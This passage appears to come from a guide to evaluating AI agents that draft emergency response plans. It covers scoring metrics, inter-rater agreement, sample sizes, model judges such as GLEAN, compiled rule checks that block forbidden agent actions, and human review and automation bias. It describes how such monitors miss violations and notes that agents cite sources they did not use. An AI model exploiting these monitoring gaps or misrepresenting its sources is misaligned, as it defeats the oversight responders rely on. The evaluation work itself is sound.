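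Even a suitable measure needs calibration, because a number like 0.75 has no obvious meaning. Kanda and colleagues took 4,973 correct procedures and removed, merged or reworded 10%, 30% or 50% of the steps, then recorded how seven automatic scores changed. BERTScore, a common measure of text similarity, fell from 0.81 to 0.68 as deletions rose from 10% to 30%, but then rose to 0.72 at 50%. The software compared only as many steps as the shorter version had, and the few early steps that remained happened to match well.

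A measure that compares the structure of two procedures was steadier, but it relied on matching steps by their wording. When Kanda and colleagues reworded half the steps without changing their meaning, the score fell below 1 for 59% of the procedures. They recommend an alert for missing steps when the score is below 0.75, but found that this would fail to flag 41.6% of the procedures that had lost 30% of their steps. Rewording alone set off false alarms in up to 21.5% of cases.

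An agency can run the same experiment on a small scale. It takes drafts that experts have approved, deletes a known critical action from some, rewords others without changing their meaning, and checks whether the score separates the two groups. If it does not, no threshold will make the score safe to rely on.

### Correlation is not agreement

Researchers often defend a scoring method by showing that its results correlate with experts' scores. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not whether they are equal.

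Suppose an expert gives five drafts 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 points, and a lenient scorer gives the same drafts 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The two sets of scores have a perfect correlation of 1.0. But with a pass mark of 65, the expert approves one draft and the lenient scorer approves three. They disagree on two of the five drafts, both of which the expert would have rejected.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement on decisions like these, with an allowance for luck:

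κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of cases on which the two scorers agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one approves a draft. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, Pₒ is 0.60 and Pₑ is 0.44, so kappa is only 0.29.

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Judge's Verdict*, where a judge that always scores 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45. They compared 54 language models with human scorers on 1,994 answers. Thirty-six models reached a correlation of at least 0.80, but only 27 also agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, therefore reports agreement at the pass mark separately for pass-or-fail decisions.

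Correlation is still useful for deciding which of two agents is better, since a scorer equally harsh to both will rank them correctly. But it doesn't show whether a particular draft is good enough to approve.

The correlation of 0.92 that Mao and colleagues report for EpiPlanAgent is even harder to interpret. They describe it as a correlation between scores for the system's text and scores for experts' text about the same scenarios. It could be high simply because some scenarios were easier for both the system and the experts. If the system had left the same critical action out of every plan, all its scores might have dropped by a similar amount, and the correlation could have stayed at 0.92. The completeness score is more informative because it at least compares each plan with a list of required actions.

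### Agreement between expert raters

An agency needs to know how closely experts agree with each other before it compares an automatic score with theirs. Three experts scored EpiPlanAgent's plans, but Mao and colleagues do not report how closely the experts agreed, so readers cannot tell how much the scores depended on who gave them.

Agreement tends to fall as the task requires more interpretation. Besides the studies already mentioned, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports agreement among experts who graded essays from Thailand's bar examination. The studies used different versions of kappa, so only the broad pattern is meaningful.

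| Task | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Assigning a coding agent's actions to four phases (Liu and colleagues) | 0.99 |
| Comparing an answer with a reference answer on a three-point scale (Han and colleagues) | 0.80 |
| Judging the steps of a drafted procedure (Khondaker and colleagues) | 0.66 |
| Grading bar examination essays (*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*) | 0.47 |

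Scoring a response plan is most like the third task, in which all three annotators agreed on 57.2% of 250 decisions and at least two agreed on 97.6%. Two annotators chosen at random would therefore agree on about 71% of decisions. A difference of a few points between two agents means little if changing the scorer could produce the same difference.

Disagreement between experts can also reveal a fault in the plan. The bar examiners disagreed mostly about three of the 15 answers, all on a point that the regulations do not cover. If two experts disagree about which actions a plan requires in the same incident, averaging their scores hides the problem. The plan's owner should decide what the plan requires, and may need to rewrite the passage.

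Two people can score the same sample of drafts independently, each starting with their own list of required actions. The agency should report their agreement on the lists, the matches, the fields and the critical failures separately. Percentage agreement is misleading for rare events. Suppose both check the same 100 drafts, and one finds critical failures in three while the other finds them in two different ones. They agree on 95% of the drafts but on none of the failures, and kappa is slightly below zero.

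How well a model's scores agree with human ratings also depends on who the raters are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one model's scores for 1,600 summaries with the ratings of two groups. The correlations were between 0.43 and 0.61 with three experts, and between 0.03 and 0.07 with five crowdworkers. Anyone who claims that a score "agrees with humans" should therefore specify which humans. For a dengue plan, the raters should be people who have run outbreak responses under that plan.

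### How many scenarios a test needs

The failure rate may be above zero even if no critical failures occur in testing. After n independent scenarios without a critical failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the same formula used for the altered-plan test. For more than about 30 scenarios, 3/n is a good approximation.

| Scenarios without a critical failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
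|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The first row is the number of scenarios in the EpiPlanAgent evaluation. Even if no plan in that evaluation had a critical failure, the result would have been compatible with a true failure rate as high as one in six. Sixty scenarios without a critical failure lower that upper limit to about 5%, and about 300 lower it to 1%. If one of the 60 drafts has a critical failure, the limit rises to 7.7%.

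These limits depend on the scenarios being independent, and rewording one incident five times does not produce five independent scenarios. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction for this:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of related scenarios in each group, and ρ is how strongly their results are correlated, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose an agency writes five versions of each of 12 incidents, making 60 scenarios, and ρ is 0.5. The effective number of scenarios is 60/3 = 20, and the upper limit is about 14% instead of 5%. Kaur treats this substitution as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the groups for the final figure.

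Repeated runs show whether the agent is consistent on an incident, but they add little evidence about other incidents. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, which identified four problem cases among 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, but the report did not give the number of bad responses, so readers could not work out how often a user would see one. An agency should state the number of incidents, the number of runs for each and whether one bad run makes the whole incident count as a failure.

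The limit also covers only the failures that scorers notice. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing harms in medical research, recommends checking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a trial reports no harm. If scorers catch 80% of critical failures, the upper limit after a clean result on 60 scenarios rises from 4.9% to about 6.1%. The agency can estimate the share that scorers catch by planting known failures among the drafts.

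The limit also applies only to incidents like those in the test. Sixty tidy reports of confirmed dengue are weak evidence of how the agent will handle a garbled phone call about an unknown fever. The agency should draw scenarios from its real incident log where it can, and report results for difficult groups separately. Each group then needs enough scenarios, because 60 spread evenly over six types of incident leave only ten for each, with an upper limit of 26%.

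Comparing two versions of an agent takes far more scenarios than setting a limit on one version's failure rate. Kaur calculates that a test would need about 3,700 scenarios per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Few agencies could have experts score that many drafts. A small agency can still run both versions on the same few dozen incidents and examine each draft that got worse, which may reveal a new fault even when the totals are too small to compare. Once developers have used those incidents to repair the agent, the next test needs new incidents.

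## Automatic checks: model judges and formal rules

Experts cannot score every draft an agent produces, so an agency needs software to check most drafts before anyone acts on them. Some checks use a model judge, a language model that rates another model's output, in this case by comparing the draft with the source plan. Others use formal rules, which state requirements from the plan in a form that an ordinary program can test.

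The wording of a requirement usually determines which check to use. A program can test "notify the fire service before entry" consistently, because only the order of two events matters. "Open a shelter suitable for elderly residents" needs a model judge, because "suitable" isn't defined in a form a program can test.

| Requirement | Better check | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline, order, quantity or threshold | Formal rule | A wrong time or value in the input |
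| Forbidden action, or one that needs approval | Formal rule | The action appears under another name |
| A passage supports the action that cites it | Model judge | Accepting partial support |
| A free-text report meets a condition | Model judge | Guessing a missing fact |
| The chosen plan fits better than its neighbours | Model judge that compares plans | Leaving the right plan out of the comparison |

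### How GLEAN rates each step

The simplest model judge reads a whole draft and gives one verdict. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, describe a more careful method called GLEAN. They built it to check agents that diagnose patients by reading the history, requesting examinations one at a time and then naming a disease. It works in five steps:

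1. A model extracts the disease from the agent's final diagnosis. Software finds guidelines with matching titles and keeps the best one or the best three.
2. For each step the agent took, the judge receives the earlier steps, the new findings, the agent's action and a guideline. It must answer YES or NO, and its instructions require a NO if the step is premature, contradicts key facts or skips a required check. The rating is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO.
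3. Software converts each rating s into log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), and adds the results. A rating of 0.5 contributes nothing, a higher one raises the total and a lower one reduces it.
4. A formula fitted to 100 runs with known outcomes converts the total into a probability that the diagnosis is correct.
5. If that probability is too uncertain, the system retrieves one more guideline for the diagnosis and two for rival diagnoses, then recalculates.

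For three steps rated 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, the sum is:

ln(0.9/0.1) + ln(0.3/0.7) + ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 2.20 − 0.85 + 1.39 = 2.74

Without correction, log-odds of 2.74 would mean a 94% chance that the diagnosis is correct. That is probably too high, because a lenient judge also rates bad runs highly. The fourth step corrects for this with the formula P = 1 / (1 + e^−(wS + b)), where S is the total log-odds and w and b come from the 100 known runs. With invented values of w = 0.6 and b = −0.4, the same total would give 78%.

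GLEAN also halves the weight of all earlier steps each time the agent takes a new one, because the first steps rest on little information. The total for the three ratings is then about 1.51. Halving makes sense for a diagnosis, where a scan near the end may determine the answer. It would be a poor choice for a response plan, because in a draft with ten actions, the first would count 1/512 as much as the last, even if the first was isolating the patient. An agency that adapts the method should give the steps equal weight and test critical actions separately.

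When GLEAN uses three guidelines, it combines each step's average rating with its lowest rating. The lowest rating alone worked almost as well as both together, and clearly better than the average alone. A conflict with one guideline therefore seems more informative than general agreement with several.

### The test on three diseases

Zhang and colleagues used hospital records of patients with diverticulitis, cholecystitis or pancreatitis (inflammations of the bowel, gallbladder and pancreas). Two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-30B, served as both agents and judges. For each model, the researchers assembled 2,000 runs, half of which ended in the correct diagnosis.

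The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a correct diagnosis receives a higher score than an incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gives 1. The table shows how AUROC rose for Qwen2.5-7B with each added part of the method, using one guideline per diagnosis.

| What the judge used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The patient's information and the final diagnosis | 0.65 |
| The agent's steps as well | 0.69 |
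| A guideline as well | 0.79 |
| Separate ratings for each step, added together | 0.85 |
| Calibration as well | 0.86 |

Calibration barely changed the ranking, but it reduced the average gap between the stated and actual probabilities from 0.22 to 0.04. The smaller gap matters if an agency wants to set a threshold, such as sending every draft below 90% to a person.

The guideline was the most important part of the method. With the guideline left empty and everything else unchanged, AUROC was 0.63. A short abstract raised it to 0.76, and the detailed text raised it to 0.86. In a separate analysis of 5,000 partly completed runs, a judge without guidelines could not reliably distinguish runs that led to correct diagnoses from those that did not. A judge that works from memory is therefore a weak check, for much the same reason that an agent working from memory is unreliable.

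Using three guidelines raised AUROC to 0.91, and the extra checks on uncertain cases raised it to 0.93. Rating each step did not always help. For pancreatitis, with both models, a judge that had a guideline and gave a single verdict did slightly better than GLEAN with one guideline.

GLEAN can also choose among several attempts. When each agent produced 16 candidate diagnoses per patient and GLEAN selected the highest-scoring one, average accuracy for the two agents rose from 55.6% to 77.5%. Choosing the diagnosis that most candidates agreed on would have raised it to 69.7%, so about 14 of the 22 points did not require a guideline.

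### A probability of what?

GLEAN estimates the probability that a diagnosis is correct, not the probability that the run followed the guideline. Its calibration data labelled each run a success or failure by whether the diagnosis was right, regardless of whether the run followed the guideline. To get a probability of fidelity, an agency would have to calibrate the method on drafts that experts had passed or failed against the plan.

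It would also have to repeat the calibration after changing its agent. When Zhang and colleagues applied the Qwen3-30B judge to the other model's runs, the judge still ranked them well, but the gap between stated and actual probabilities doubled from about 0.06 to 0.12.

Another weakness is that GLEAN rates only the steps an agent took. The judge may mark down a step that comes too early because the agent skipped an earlier one. But if a draft leaves out its last action, such as the report to a health authority, there is no later step to mark down. A check for missing actions therefore has to start from the response plan and look for each of its actions in the draft.

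The most serious problem for a planning agent is that GLEAN picks its guidelines from the agent's own conclusion. Suppose a patient has chikungunya and the agent concludes that it is dengue. GLEAN would retrieve dengue guidelines, and the steps might match them well, since the two diseases are so similar. The checks of rival diagnoses address this by rating the same steps against guidelines for other diseases:

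corrected log-odds = log-odds for the chosen guideline − 0.2 × log-odds for the best-matching rival

A step that scores 0.9 against the dengue guideline has its rating lowered to 0.87 if it scores 0.8 against the chikungunya guideline, or raised to 0.93 if it scores only 0.1. The correction is small for a single step but adds up over a run. Zhang and colleagues also tried a factor of 0.5, which ranked the diagnoses slightly better but made the probabilities less accurate.

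With three guidelines and Qwen2.5-7B, the rival checks alone raised AUROC from 0.914 to 0.930. The rivals came from other diagnoses the agents had given to patients with the same disease. Choosing them this way required knowing which disease each patient had, so in a real incident someone would have to list the likely confusions in advance.

The rival checks also run only when the first probability is uncertain. If the researchers measured uncertainty with natural logarithms, the checks run for probabilities between about 20% and 80%, so a wrong diagnosis that scores 95% would never be compared with a rival. An agency with a few dozen plans can compare every draft with the closest alternatives.

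### Agreement as a warning sign

Some systems estimate confidence from how often models agree, without rereading the source. *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025) tested this on US treatment guidelines for lung cancer. Thirteen cancer doctors traced 121 patients' records through the guidelines' decision tree, taking 46.5 minutes per case on average. Language models then traced the same records, and the researchers compared the recommended treatments.

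The best models, GPT-5 and o3, matched the doctors' treatment in only 36% of cases. The task is hard for people too. When two doctors separately traced the same 11 cases, they agreed on the treatment 64% of the time, though the sample is too small for a precise figure.

Unell and colleagues then trained a small classifier to predict which recommendations were right. Its most useful inputs were how consistently a model answered when run ten times and how many other models gave the same answer. The classifier's average AUROC was 0.80. The highest, 0.98, was for Llama 3.3, which was right in only 11% of cases, so its failures were easy to predict. For DeepSeek-R1, consistency had almost no relation to accuracy.

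Disagreement between outputs can show where a plan is hard to apply, although comparing them cannot reveal an error they all share, as with the cyberattack planners. About 40% of the models' errors occurred at the five points in the guideline where their own repeated runs disagreed most, mainly over tumour staging and whether earlier care had followed the guideline. An agency could run its agent ten times on each test incident, find the instructions on which the drafts differ, and clarify them or write rules for them.

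### One judge for each question

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared one general judge with six specialised ones. Each specialised judge had its own question, such as whether the plan was good, whether the agent had followed it, or whether the agent had used its tools correctly. They were tested on 59 runs of a research agent in which people had marked 281 errors.

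Together, the six specialised judges found 95% of the errors, while the general judge found 55%, even with a description of how the agent worked. The difference was largest for minor errors, of which the specialised judges found 81% and the general judge at most 30%. The specialised judges also identified the exact step at fault for 86% of all errors, compared with 49% for the general judge.

The plan-adherence judge is the most relevant here. It found 89% of the adherence errors, but only 52% of its warnings matched an error that people had marked. Some of the other warnings were probably right, because the researchers noticed real errors that the original annotators had missed. The figures also depend on who decides whether a judge has found an error. Human reviewers decided that the tool-use judge had found 97% of the relevant errors, while an automatic grader put the figure at 79% for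 the same judge instructions.

This judge compared the agent's actions with the agent's own plan. An agent that left a required notification out of its plan and then followed that plan would pass. To check fidelity, the judge needs the expert plan instead. Most of the researchers work at Snowflake, a data company that also supplied one of the agents they tested, but the 95% figure comes from a public set of runs.

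A response-planning system could divide the work similarly. One judge would check whether the cited passage supports each action, another whether the incident report contains the fact that triggers the action, and a third whether each "not applicable" has a sound reason. A specific scoring guide also makes judges more consistent. Jia and colleagues had software rewrite their least consistent judge's instructions in more detail, and agreement between its repeated scores rose from 0.63 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement.

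### Checking that a passage supports an action

When every action in a draft cites a passage, code can confirm that the passage exists, and a model judge can check whether it supports the action. The instructions in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers, are a good template for the second check. The judge receives a claim, the question that prompted it and the guideline text. It must copy the supporting words exactly and list each passage separately. If the text supports only part of the claim, the judge must answer "false".

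If a draft orders the district CDC to investigate a dengue case within 24 hours but cites a passage that contains only the deadline, the claim fails under these instructions because the passage does not name the responsible body. Requiring exact quotations also lets ordinary code search the plan for them, so the judge cannot pass an action on invented evidence.

The instructions treat the question as context but never as evidence. A planning agent needs to make the same distinction. An incident report can establish that a patient is 24 years old or that a road is flooded, but a caller's insistence that the whole street has to leave is not evidence that the plan requires an evacuation.

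Recent comparisons with experts suggest that models do this check fairly well. In *MedProbeBench* (2026), three senior medical experts and GPT-4.1 labelled the same 200 pairs of claims and references. GPT-4.1 had a precision of 87.3% and a recall of 85.6%. If those figures refer to pairs labelled "supported", as seems likely, the experts rejected about one in eight of the pairs that the model accepted.

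*MedAgent-R1* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with two physicians on 300 cited claims. The model and the physicians agreed on 91.3%, and most disagreements involved a small inference. For example, a source advised against a treatment when a measure of kidney function was below 30, and the claim was that a patient at 72 needed no change of dose. The physicians accepted 82% of such inferences, and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%.

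The stricter reading is defensible, since a drug can be allowed at a certain level and still need a lower dose. For a response plan, it is safer for the judge to be too strict than too lenient, but this takes up more of reviewers' time. If a plan requires an underpass to be closed when the river passes 4 metres, a strict judge may flag a draft that keeps it open at 3 metres, because the plan doesn't explicitly include that rule. The agency can reduce such warnings by writing the obvious consequences into its plan records.

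An agent can cite a passage that supports its answer without having used that passage. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites earlier research in which models added up to 57% of their citations after answering from memory. A support check would pass many of these citations, so it cannot replace the altered-plan test.

### From a sentence to a test

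To turn "notify before entry" into a rule, someone first has to decide which recorded events count as notification and entry. The rule can then use temporal logic, the notation for order that some systems also use while drafting:

(¬entry U notify) ∨ □¬entry

Here ¬ means "not". Read from left to right, the rule allows no entry until a notification has happened, or no entry at all. A program that reads the events in order would give these results:

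| Events | Result |
|---|---|
| Notify, then enter | Pass |
| Enter, then notify | Fail, at the moment of entry |
| Notify, never enter | Pass |
| Neither | Pass |

The last row may be surprising because the rule fixes the order but does not require anyone to notify the fire service. If the plan requires notification in every case, it needs a second rule, ◇notify, which means that notification must happen at some point. The definition of "notify" matters just as much, because an email to the wrong office will satisfy the rule if any outgoing message counts.

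"Within 24 hours" needs two recorded times and a subtraction:

time of completion − time of trigger ≤ 24 hours

Suppose a laboratory confirms a dengue case at 09:00 on 1 August, and the plan counts the reporting deadline from that time. An investigation report submitted at 08:30 the next morning passes, and one submitted at 09:30 fails. If there is no report by 20:00 on 1 August, the program has to treat the result as pending and check again at the deadline. For a draft that nobody has carried out, the program compares the drafted deadline with the one in the plan record.

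*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a rule-checking system for agents that act through software, which includes both tests. It can block an action just before it happens or check a record of past actions. Its rule that a policy check must come before a refund has the same form as the rule for entry. It checks deadlines by testing how much time has passed since an earlier event.

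ContrAgent evaluates its rules when an event occurs, so an emergency agency would also need a timer. Otherwise, a deadline could pass unnoticed while the agent was idle.

### Compiled rules against prompts and a judge

The best comparison of these methods uses SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures. (It is separate from SOP-Bench, the industrial benchmark by Nandi and colleagues.) *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) described the first version, which had 663 tasks in areas such as banking and healthcare. The current version (Li and ten co-authors, 2025) covers seven areas and has more than 900 test cases.

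An action in the procedures may depend on one condition, on all of several, on any one of several, or on a chain that the agent must check in order. To schedule a driving test, for example, an agent must verify that the person is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test. The researchers created cases by making different conditions true or false, which is also a good way for an agency to test its own rules.

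In the first version, an agent passed a task only if a program confirmed that each action met its conditions, the final database matched the one that correct behaviour would produce, and the agent made the required checks before acting. The last test catches agents that guess correctly without checking. Early pass rates ranged from 31% for Llama 3.1 70B to 69% for GPT-4o, and newer models would do better.

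Xiao and colleagues compared four setups on SOPBench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and 40 tasks in each of the seven areas. The procedure permitted some tasks and forbade others.

| Setup | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second model judging every action | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
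| Compiled rules | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The judging model kept the agent safe mainly by blocking too many actions. The more actions a task has, the more likely the judge is to block a correct one. A judge that wrongly blocked one correct action in four would let only about 24% of five-action tasks through.

For simple procedures with one or two conditions, the prompted agent completed 87% of permitted tasks, compared with 78% for the agent with compiled rules. For procedures with ten or more conditions, the prompted agent completed only 18%, while the agent with compiled rules completed all of them. With a weaker agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the compiled rules still blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, while the share blocked by prompting alone fell from 94% to 45%.

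A blocked agent receives a message with the step it must take first, such as checking the policy before issuing a refund, and can then usually finish the task. In healthcare, though, success fell from 90% to 83% because the agent sometimes gave up instead of trying again.

An emergency agency would probably benefit less from compiled rules than these results suggest. SOPBench's procedures already exist as structured conditions, so Xiao and colleagues did not have to extract them from a 120-page plan. The agent was also an older model, and a current one might follow a long prompt better. Xiao and Liu work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

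The rules missed far more violations in a second test, on recorded runs from 23 models. They caught about 75% of the 5,435 runs that had broken a procedure, and only 55% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The false alarm rate was below 1% for 19 of the 23 models. Xiao and colleagues traced the misses to gaps in what the rules covered. Correcting the most influential input raised the share caught by only 0.3 percentage points. Passing every rule is therefore weaker evidence that a run followed procedure than one would expect from the 98% figure.

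### What rules cannot test

The most obvious limit of formal rules is vague wording. CISA requires technology contractors to report incidents "promptly", and no program can test that until someone chooses a number of hours. Choosing a number changes the plan, so the plan's owner should make that choice, not the developer. If the owner wants to keep the wording flexible, a model judge can flag reports that look late and let a person decide.

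Xiao and colleagues met a similar limit with customer-service policies from another benchmark. They wrote 37 rules that a program could check from the agent's actions, and left out rules that depended on facts in the database. A report that a draft "passed all rules" should therefore list the requirements that no rule covers.

Rule checks also count minor and serious violations equally. On the same benchmark, there was no task that Claude 3.7 completed in all four attempts without breaking a rule. Nearly all of its otherwise successful runs broke one minor rule, which forbids sending the user text and using a tool in the same turn. With that rule excluded, Claude 3.7 completed 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks cleanly in all four attempts in the three areas tested. An agency should record how serious each rule is so that trivial failures don't hide dangerous ones.

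Rules also depend on their input facts, and a program gives a definite answer even when those facts are wrong. Missing facts can be worse. For example, a rule that begins "if the case is suspected or confirmed" passes when nobody has filled in the case status, because its condition is never met. Programs should return "unknown" for an empty field rather than a pass.

The rule may also be a bad translation of the plan. ContrAgent uses a language model to turn each sentence into a formula with blanks. Ordinary code then fills the blanks with tests from a fixed list, and the system translates the formula back into English for a person to review. Another program looks for sets of rules that cannot all hold at once, such as a minimum of seven calls and a maximum of five.

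These precautions catch malformed and contradictory rules, but they miss a wrong rule that is well formed and consistent. Suppose the plan reads "notify the fire service before entry, unless someone inside is in immediate danger", and the formal rule omits the exception. The English version of that rule, "no entry before notifying the fire service", sounds sensible. Only a reviewer who compares it with the original sentence will see that it would block a rescue.

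Xiao and colleagues inspected their rules by hand before the experiments and left the correctness of fully automatic translation to future work. Because Xie and Du's method produced translation errors, a person should compare every rule with its source.

Examples are the best protection against translation errors. For each rule, the plan's owner can write at least one sequence of events that should pass and one that should fail, working from the plan rather than the formula. Xiao and colleagues tested rules about order, history and number in a similar way, using sequences in which each action was legitimate but the combination was not, and the rules flagged all of them. Each exception in the plan also needs its own example. For the entry rule, the owner should include a rescue with no prior notification, which has to pass.

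### An order for the checks

Checks that use ordinary code should run first, because they take almost no compute and always give the same result for the same input. Running them first also reduces the work left for every later check.

1. Code confirms that each action cites a record from the current edition, and that the quotation and deadline match. Actions that fail go back to the agent for repair, and the others continue with their source passages attached.
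2. Code compares the draft with the full set of retrieved records. Every record must have a matching action or a reason why it does not apply. Missing actions go back to the agent. The reasons go on to a judge, because code cannot tell whether they are true.
3. Formal rules test order, deadlines, thresholds and forbidden actions. They pass on any result of "unknown", along with the requirements that have no rule.
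4. A judge checks whether each passage supports its action and copies out the supporting words, which code then looks up in the plan. Unsupported and partly supported actions go forward with a label.
5. Another judge compares the incident report with the facts behind each conditional action and each "not applicable". It turns missing facts into questions for the responder.
6. A third judge compares the incident with the closest rival plans. If one fits about as well, the draft goes forward with the name of that plan and the fact that would decide between them.
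7. A person receives the draft with the unresolved items at the top, starting with those that affect critical actions.

A draft based on the wrong plan can pass the first five checks, so the sixth should run even if they produce no warnings. If there isn't time for all the checks, the responder should receive the draft with a list of those that have not run.

Broken rules and judges' warnings also need different treatment. A broken rule should stop the action until the agent repairs the draft or a person decides that the rule is wrong, and no model judge should be able to override that stop. A judge's warning is less certain, so a person should review the action while it stays in the draft. If the judge is wrong, deleting the action would remove something the plan requires.

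## Human review and justified departures from the plan

A draft can pass every automatic check and still send a fire crew to the wrong street, because the checks compare the draft with an incident report and a plan, and either of those may be wrong.

Software can flag a missing fact, but checking whether a stated fact is true often takes a phone call or a visit. A caller may have given the wrong address, or a river gauge may be stuck. The reviewer also has to judge whether the plan fits. Someone who knows the district may realise that the flood plan was written for a slowly rising river, while today's water is coming from a burst reservoir. Finally, the reviewer may have to decide whether to depart from the plan, which requires authority as well as knowledge.

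### How often reviewers miss errors

Editing a drafted message is fairly similar to approving a drafted plan. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. At least 13 doctors missed each error, the average doctor missed two-thirds of them, and only one corrected all four. Five doctors noticed that one draft had mistaken signs of a life-threatening complication of diabetes in a child for a stomach bug.

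According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least one in five must have edited the draft and left the error in. An agency therefore can't assume that a reviewer who edited a draft also caught its errors.

A randomised trial gives better evidence that bad advice causes mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning,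 compared with 84.9% for the others, and the gap after adjustment was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The training clearly wasn't enough to prevent these mistakes, but it may have reduced them, as the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

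Review also tends to become less thorough over time. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of security teams, one manager predicted that once people trust a model, "they skip the review, because it's easier". A survey of clinicians, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, found that they checked 70% of AI-drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had come across errors checked more. Some may have sensibly concentrated on the riskiest passages, but the survey could not distinguish this from carelessness.

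Biro and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, reviewers will check a more accurate agent's drafts less carefully and be more likely to miss the errors that remain. An agency can counter this by planting errors in practice drafts, never live ones, and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed.

Less evidence comes from emergency work. In a simulated rescue in *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026), people supported by a model saved more victims per step but not significantly more in total. Eye tracking showed they also looked at each part of the scene more briefly. A reviewer given a finished draft may likewise spend less time on the incident itself.

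Human review can still remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. People approving response plans may catch fewer errors than clinicians checking such notes, because clinicians remember the consultation, while plan approvers have usually not seen the incident.

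### When a source passage makes a wrong answer convincing

The obvious remedy is to show the source beside each action, and doctors seem to value this. *Application of Large Language Models in Chronic Disease Care* summarises a randomised study in which a retrieval system for urological cancers scored 84% for verifiability, compared with 35% for ChatGPT. Doctors also trusted the retrieval system more, but that trust is useful only if it falls when the system is wrong.

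In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how 46 doctors working in dermatology used an AI system's answers. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw the system's answer to each one with its sources. After judging whether each source supported the system's answer, the doctor could change their own. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

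Their willingness to change depended heavily on the sources:

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the system | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, system right: doctor adopted the system's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, system wrong: doctor kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The second row is worrying, though it covers only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the sources experimentally, and no group saw answers without sources, so a persuasive answer may have made its sources look better rather than the reverse. Still, their explanation is plausible. A passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that settles the question, and doctors did not reliably notice when that evidence was missing.

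They suggest testing designs that warn when retrieval was weak, distinguish sources that prove an answer from those that only match its topic, and require a check before anyone changes their answer. For a response plan, the screen could highlight the exact words that support each field, since highlighting the whole passage would hide unsupported details. If a dengue passage prescribes an investigation but no deadline, the screen should leave a visible gap beside the "24 hours" in the draft to show that the passage doesn't support it.

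### Which review designs help

One possible safeguard is to have reviewers form a judgement before they see the draft. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether this order matters with 70 US doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. One group consulted the model from the start and scored 85%. The other group scored 75% when assessing each case alone, and 82% after seeing the model's opinion and a summary of where it agreed and disagreed with theirs. The overall difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance, although the group that consulted the model first scored 8.9 points higher on final diagnoses and next steps.

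These results do not settle which order is better for a planning agent. The model did well on the cases by itself, so doctors in the trial mostly benefited from accepting good advice. The trial included no planted errors, so it could not show which order helps people reject bad advice. Everett and colleagues also saw signs that the doctors' answers had influenced the model, although its instructions required an independent analysis first. An agency that wants two independent opinions should therefore keep the reviewer's notes out of the agent's prompt until the agent has finished its draft.

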